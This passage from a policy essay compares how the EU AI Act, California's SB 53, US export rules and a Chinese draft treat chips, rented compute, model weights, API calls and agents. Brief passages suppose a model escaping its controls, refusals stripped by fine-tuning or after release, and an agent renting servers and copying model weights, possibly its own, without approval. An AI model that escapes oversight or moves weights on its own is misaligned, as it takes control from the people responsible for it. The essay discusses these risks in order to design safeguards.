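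The Act has no separate category for agents. The software company in Estonia provides an "AI system", a term defined broadly enough to include software that acts with some autonomy and affects its surroundings. The company's duties depend on how the agent is used. It has few if the agent orders flour, but an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk and will need human oversight, logs and accuracy checks once that part of the Act applies. The developer in Seattle has to consider agents when it tests a model with systemic risk, and the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk.

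That arrangement sensibly divides the work between the company that knows the model and the one that knows the job. But agents can also be dangerous outside the listed uses. The 48 flour orders came from an ordinary business tool, which a list of sensitive occupations would not have covered.

### California and the case for regulating developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties even more directly on the developer. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company whose annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

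A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The law defines release as making the model available for somebody else to use, modify or copy, which covers both an API and a download. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

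Large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, a requirement that matches none of the five events. A laboratory could use a powerful model to run experiments for six months before any customer hears of it. During that time the model could escape its controls or a thief could steal it, even with no shipment, download or outside API call. The EU's test, which is whether a model has been placed on the market, largely leaves out models that stay inside the laboratory.

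Dean Ball, the critic of open weights, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed going further and choosing which companies to regulate without measuring any particular model. A law might cover every company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators could then examine how the company makes decisions, guards its secrets and uses its own systems, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank and not only its individual loans. The company would not avoid regulation by training several medium-sized models or by using more computation at inference.

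There are good reasons for this approach. The developer knows most about the model and can correct many faults before anybody receives it. One thorough investigation also costs much less than a separate one for each customer. A rule based on channels gives the developer a reason to choose the channel with the fewest duties. Much of the legal trouble over the June order arose because the government used an export power to address a safety concern. If it had been able to require Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, it would not have needed to ask whether a Canadian in Seattle was receiving an export.

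A company test can miss a small laboratory that builds a dangerous specialised model for far less than $1 billion. A revenue threshold also favours developers that publish their weights. They may earn much less than a company selling API access to an equally capable model, so SB 53 could require less of them even though their releases are irreversible. Spending is a better measure in this respect, since publishing a model does not make it cheaper to develop. But officials can look up a company's revenue in its accounts much more easily than they can decide what counts as spending on AI research.

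### What can ignore the channel

Rules based on the developer work well for questions that have one answer per model, such as whether the model can find unknown software flaws, what the developer trained it on, and whether the developer followed its own safety plan. The answers don't depend on where the customer is or whether the customer has the weights, so it would be pointless to run one set of tests for API users and another for people who download the same model.

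Deciding who may receive something is a different question. Suppose a government wants to keep the Seattle model from a foreign military laboratory. It can make an API provider close the laboratory's account, or vet the buyers of copies before a sale, but a published model has no list of recipients to check. A law that merely barred developers from supplying the laboratory "by any means" would still need a different enforcement method for each case, and for open publication only a ban on publishing to anyone would be effective.

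Reporting duties are somewhere in between. Every developer can have the same duty to report a serious incident, but an API provider may find one in its own logs, while the developer of an open model may learn of it from news reports. A regulator should expect different evidence from each but still require both to report what they know.

The hardest case for this division is an existing model released unchanged through a new channel. Suppose the Seattle developer has offered a model only through its API for a year. In tests, the model succeeds in 40 of 100 simulated break-ins, but in only one when a classifier on the company's servers screens the requests. The developer reports both results, then decides to publish the weights.

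The classifier stays on the servers. The model's ability is unchanged, but the number of successes, which is what matters to the public, rises from one to at least 40, and perhaps higher once somebody trains away the model's remaining refusals. SB 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, and this model appears to be neither. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model, which may help, but the developer writes that framework itself. The AI Act handles this case better because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is continuous. The model has been on the European market for a year, so publication doesn't restart the Act's duties, but the continuing one should make the developer reconsider.

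The Chinese draft would mark the change from API calls to publication most clearly. Under it, a Shenzhen developer in the same position would have exported nothing during the year of API calls, but would need a licence on the day it published. The licence would be automatic, though, and the ministry's published answers do not suggest that anyone would ask about break-ins.

So a duty to test can ignore the channel when the test measures what a model can do, but not when it measures the safeguards around the model. A law that regulates the developer could deal with this by requiring a new assessment, with every server-side safeguard switched off, before a hosted model's weights go to anyone outside the company. The developer would already have most of the results, but it would have to justify the release based on the 40 rather than the one.

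## Cases that fall under several rules at once

Within a few months, a data centre can import chips, rent them to a company that trains a model, and run the finished model for that company's customers. Different rules apply along the way, because the answers to the six practical questions change from one event to the next:

| | Shipping a chip | Training on rented chips | Transferring or publishing weights | API call | Agent's act |
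|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes hands? | A physical object | Machine time, then a file of weights | A complete copy of the model | Text or other output | Perhaps money, goods or a changed record |
| Who has custody? | The buyer | The operator has the chips, the tenant the weights | The sender and every recipient | The provider has the model, the customer the answer | Depends on the act |
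| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Only with the buyer's help | The rental, but not weights already downloaded | Not after publication; a court might order a known recipient to delete | Future calls, but not past answers | Sometimes |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | The weights, but not the chips | Yes, exactly | The answers, but not the model | Only if the act delivers a file |
| Who can observe it? | Seller, carrier and customs, until delivery | The operator sees the amount of computing, rarely the job | The sender, for a private transfer; nobody sees every later copy | The provider, though often not the real user | Several companies, each seeing a part |
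| In what unit? | TPP | TPP for speed, FLOP for the total | FLOP, parameters or test scores | Tokens, added up across accounts | None that fits every act |

Training on rented chips has two answers in several rows because the tenant begins with machine time and ends with a file.

### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

Suppose a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen rents 400 GB300s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. It downloads an open model, trains it further for 60 days, and then uses the same chips to serve the resulting model to customers in Germany and Brazil.

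| Step | Main rule | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The chips arrive in Johor | US licence for Malaysia | The exporter |
| The rental begins | US licence under section 744.24, since 400 GB300s have 24 million TPP and the limit is 12 million | The operator, or whoever makes the transfer |
| The tenant downloads the open model | None | Nobody |
| The tenant trains it further | No separate US rule | The operator, under the rental licence |
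| Customers use the model | The rental licence still matters, because BIS's explanation covers running models; the EU AI Act applies in Germany | The operator; the model's original developer; the tenant for its own product |

An operator that buys new chips for this tenant needs a licence for both the destination and the end use. BIS could presumably decide both together. A neighbouring US-owned operator does not need the destination licence if it files what Stan describes as monthly reports, but it still needs the end-use licence for the same tenant.

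It can be hard to tell which company should apply. BIS puts the duty on the data centre's owner, its operator or another "party making the transfer", and these may be separate businesses. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian group. In such an arrangement, the landlord supplies the building and power and may know nothing about the customer. It is sensible to hold the company that controls the chips and signs the rental contract responsible, but because the rule says "or", each of the others can assume that somebody else has applied.

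Malaysia may add its own duties. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has also advised them not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). It is considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). An operator might then have to report the same tenant to two governments, in two formats. But Malaysian inspectors can visit Johor much more easily than American ones, so the law could justify the extra paperwork if BIS accepted the Malaysian records.

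The threshold leaves a gap because a tenant can use fewer chips for longer. At 40 per cent utilisation, 400 GB300s perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. Two hundred GB300s, which are exactly at the limit and need no end-use licence, perform the same number in 120 days, so the tenant gets the same model two months later.

Hardly anybody is responsible for the changes the tenant makes. Under the European rules, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 10^25 FLOP, the cut-off is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the tenant used less. The original developer should have considered modifications in general, but it knows nothing about this one. The Chinese draft, Announcement No. 48, probably doesn't cover the new weights either, because it concerns technology that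 moves out of China and the tenant made the weights in Malaysia. It might, however, cover sending restricted training methods from Shenzhen.

### Fine-tuning that stays with the host

A German insurer wants a closed model to write in its house style. It uploads 20,000 old letters to the Seattle developer's fine-tuning service, and the developer trains a private variant that only the insurer can call. If each letter is 1,000 tokens long, the model has 400 billion parameters and the program goes through the letters three times, the training takes at most

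6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^7) × 3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Eight GB300s could do that in about five hours.

The insurer has bought a small amount of training and will now make API calls, but no weights have moved, so there is no export of the model under the reasoning in BIS's old opinions. Section 744.24 wouldn't apply even if the insurer were headquartered in Shenzhen, because eight chips have only 4 per cent of the threshold TPP. In Europe the developer remains the model's provider, since the insurer's training is a tiny fraction of the original training.

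That seems the right result for custody, because the developer can delete the variant at any time and the filters on its servers still screen every request. If the developer used low-rank adaptation, the variant may consist of the original model plus a file of about a gigabyte. Sending that file to the insurer would technically be a transfer of weights, but the insurer couldn't run it without the original model. If the original model were open, anyone could use the file immediately. A rule that counted only the file's size or the computation used to train it would therefore treat two very different transfers alike.

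Fine-tuning can still weaken a model's refusals, whoever has custody of the weights, and the developer ran its safety tests on the unmodified version. California requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but nobody would expect one each time an insurer fine-tunes a model to its house style. The host should check the variant, because it has the weights and the uploaded letters and can run a short set of tests before the customer uses it. The insurer should answer for what it does with the letters the model writes, but not for a loss of safeguards that it has no means of measuring.

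If Congress brought managed training services under export control, a minimum job size would spare the developer from investigating the owners of every small customer like this one. A host that ran all of a customer's jobs could see whether the customer was splitting them up to stay below the minimum.

### A developer's own servers abroad

The Seattle developer wants faster service in South-East Asia. It rents a hall in Johor, installs 1,000 GB300s that it owns, and copies its closed model to them. Only its own staff can log in.

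When a company ships chips to its own data centre in Johor, copies model weights there and serves customers from it, three of the five events occur. The chips don't need a destination licence because the company is headquartered in the United States, but someone has to report the shipment. Copying the weights is an export even though the company is sending them to itself, but it ordinarily needs no licence now that BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091. The API calls that customers then make to Johor are a service.

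The Chinese draft would make it easier to license a copy of a model on the developer's own servers than a copy at a foreign bank. American law currently treats both transfers roughly the same, although only the transfer to the bank would give another company custody of the model.

No federal export rule now sets security conditions comparable to the AI Act's for an ordinary closed model. The Act requires the developer to protect a model against theft, wherever the servers are, if the model is on the European market and poses systemic risk. Encryption can protect the weights on their way to Johor, but the servers have to decrypt them to run the model, and the landlord's technicians work a few metres away. Security in the Malaysian data hall therefore depends on the European duty, where it applies, or on the developer's strong commercial interest in keeping its secrets.

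If Commerce sent this developer a letter like Anthropic's, the developer could suddenly need a licence for both the copy in Johor and the API calls. The government would have a much stronger legal case on the copy than on the calls, because the file actually leaves the country. The developer would benefit from keeping the ability to erase the copy remotely.

### An agent that rents a computer

A company in Seattle holds a licensed copy of somebody else's closed model. An employee tells an agent to sort two million customer messages by Friday for no more than $10,000. The company's own machines are busy, so the agent compares prices, opens an account with a host in Johor, rents 16 GB300s for three days and copies the model there. At $5 per chip per hour, the bill is

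16 × 72 × $5 = $5,760

which is well within the budget.

The agent has made a contract, started a rental and exported a model, and no person chose the country. The contract is the company's under the usual approach to attributing agents' acts. Section 744.24 doesn't apply, because the company is American and 16 chips have only 8 per cent of the threshold TPP. Exporting the model to Malaysia ordinarily needs no licence. But the company's agreement with the model's developer may forbid copies on other people's machines. If it does, the developer would have a claim for breach of contract, whether or not the export needed a licence.

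If the cheapest host is on the Entity List, however, sending the weights there needs a licence, and the agent has sent them without one. The company is still the natural party to hold responsible, because it gave the agent a payment card and access to the file. If a penalty depends on whether the company knew, liability is harder to decide. The agent may have opened a web page that identified the host as a listed company, and that page may be in the log, without any employee having read it. BIS's test of high probability or wilful avoidance is hard to apply to a program that reads a warning and sends the weights anyway.

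The host cannot fill this gap, because it sees only a valid card, an American company and a rental of ordinary size. Even a perfect identity check would only confirm that the customer is who it claims to be.

A better control would apply before the agent copies the weights. The company could let the agent rent computers from an approved list of hosts, but store the weights where only a named employee can release them. The agent could then make the $5,760 rental automatically, which is fairly harmless, while a person would have to approve the copying, which might be impossible to reverse. None of the export rules requires this. They penalise the unlawful transfer but don't address giving a program the means to make one. If the agent copied weights that nobody had asked it to move, possibly its own, the company would have an export problem and a more urgent security problem.

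### From buying chips to renting them

The host in Johor has customers partly because other companies can't buy the same chips. If a rule closes one channel, some of its users will look for another, and the effect of the rule depends on which one they switch to.

The evidence is strongest for the move from buying to renting. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects several cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so that contract alone is 45 times the November threshold. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in

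10^26 ÷ (15,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4 × 10^6 seconds, or 86 days

Noah Tan is more doubtful about individual tenants, and says INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may be too dismissive, since on the same assumptions 2,300 B200s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks, though 10^26 would take a year and a half.

These companies could not lawfully buy the same chips for use in China, so the restrictions probably sent them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. But American start-ups also rent chips for convenience, so some of this demand would exist without the restrictions. Chinese policy also contributes. After Washington allowed some H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its laboratories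 from buying them, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

Some buyers smuggle chips instead of switching to a lawful channel. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say their data shows that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. The criminal cases involve far fewer. One firm's estimate isn't conclusive, but if the true figure is even half as large, smuggling has been a substitute on the same scale as renting.

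### After the November rule

The rule on remote access has probably pushed some tenants elsewhere, but it's too early to say where. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news summary of that firm's data, reports that customers and suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule, and that banks have put related loans on hold. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes similar worries in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. A cancelled contract shows that demand has left one place, but not that the customer found chips in another, and a delayed contract may only be waiting for a licence.

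SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad. That is plausible for small deployments under the threshold, but a large one would face the same obstacle as training. Noah Tan warned in May that Chinese companies could move to data centres inside the United States if only foreign rentals faced limits. The November rule now limits only foreign rentals. Tan also thinks Chinese companies have probably avoided American data centres because the US government can collect intelligence there more easily, which may keep the shift small.

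Evidence for a move from renting to API use is much weaker. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the new rule and American rivals. But the large distillation campaigns took place while foreign rentals were still lawful. Chinese laboratories seem to have used API answers alongside rented chips, since they still needed chips to train the student model. An API is a good substitute for a rented cluster if a company only wants a working chatbot, but it replaces at most part of the work for a laboratory that wants its own model.

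### After the June shut-off

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the boldest claim about substitution. They write that it was no coincidence that other developers offered alternatives around the time Anthropic disabled its two models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

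Training and testing a large model takes too long for the shut-off to have caused Z.ai or Rio to build theirs. It may have affected when they released them, and it gave sellers a good slogan. Sakana's advertisement is evidence that a supplier expected customers to care about being cut off, but not of how many switched.

The longer trends have the same difficulty. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, and to about 61 per cent among the most-used models. Most of that period came before June. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, and many care a lot about price, so they probably switch more readily than a bank would. The national systems that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, Singapore's Qwen-based model and the UAE's K2-Think, both came out in 2025.

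Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen. It warns that downloads alone don't show that a model is used in products or by businesses, since one engineer can download ten models and deploy none.

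The June order probably strengthened an existing interest in open and national models, but there is no good measure of how much. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's in the meantime. A convincing test would compare foreign customers' use of open models just before and after 12 June with the earlier trend, and check whether those who switched went back in July.

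When a rule leads customers to switch from one form of access to another, its effect on government control depends as much on what they switch to as on how many switch. A Chinese company that rents chips instead of buying them depends on a cloud operator, and one that uses an API instead of renting chips depends on a model provider. But a customer who switches from an API to downloaded weights no longer depends on any supplier. A limit on chip sales could therefore leave a government with more control even if every buyer switched to renting, while a limit on API access could leave it with less even if only a few customers switched to downloaded weights.

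### Questions for a drafter

The cases suggest asking these questions in this order:

1. **What harm should the rule prevent?** If the worry is a weak safeguard, the customer's nationality may be the wrong thing to regulate, as it was for Fable 5.
2. **What will the recipient be able to use without the supplier's continuing help?** If the answer is a working model, the control has to come before the transfer. If it is a private variant on somebody else's server, the host can test it and stop it later.
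3. **Who can both see the event and prevent it?** The rule should name that party. In Johor it should be the company that controls the chips, and in Seattle it should be the company that gave its agent access to the weights.
4. **Which duties does that party already have?** Where two governments want the same record, one inspection or report should serve both if possible.
5. **How could someone get the same result just outside the rule?** The drafter should compare 400 chips for 60 days with 200 for 120, and then ask whether a refused customer is likely to move to a channel that is easier or harder to control.

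Custody comes before measurement in this order because a precise unit is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. An official can use TPP to determine exactly how fast the insurer's eight chips are, but not whether the resulting variant still refuses dangerous requests.

Some cases remain unclear even after answering all five questions. For example, a provider might reserve 250 GB300 chips for a single Chinese customer's API calls. Whether that should need a licence depends on whether the government wants to stop Chinese companies from building models or from using a lot of AI. BIS has cited both aims.

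The question about harm can also have two conflicting answers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital in Brazil can keep using the model whatever the US government decides, and so can an attacker. Because publication can't be undone, the decision has to be made beforehand, but drafters still have to judge how much risk of an attack would justify withholding the model from the hospital.
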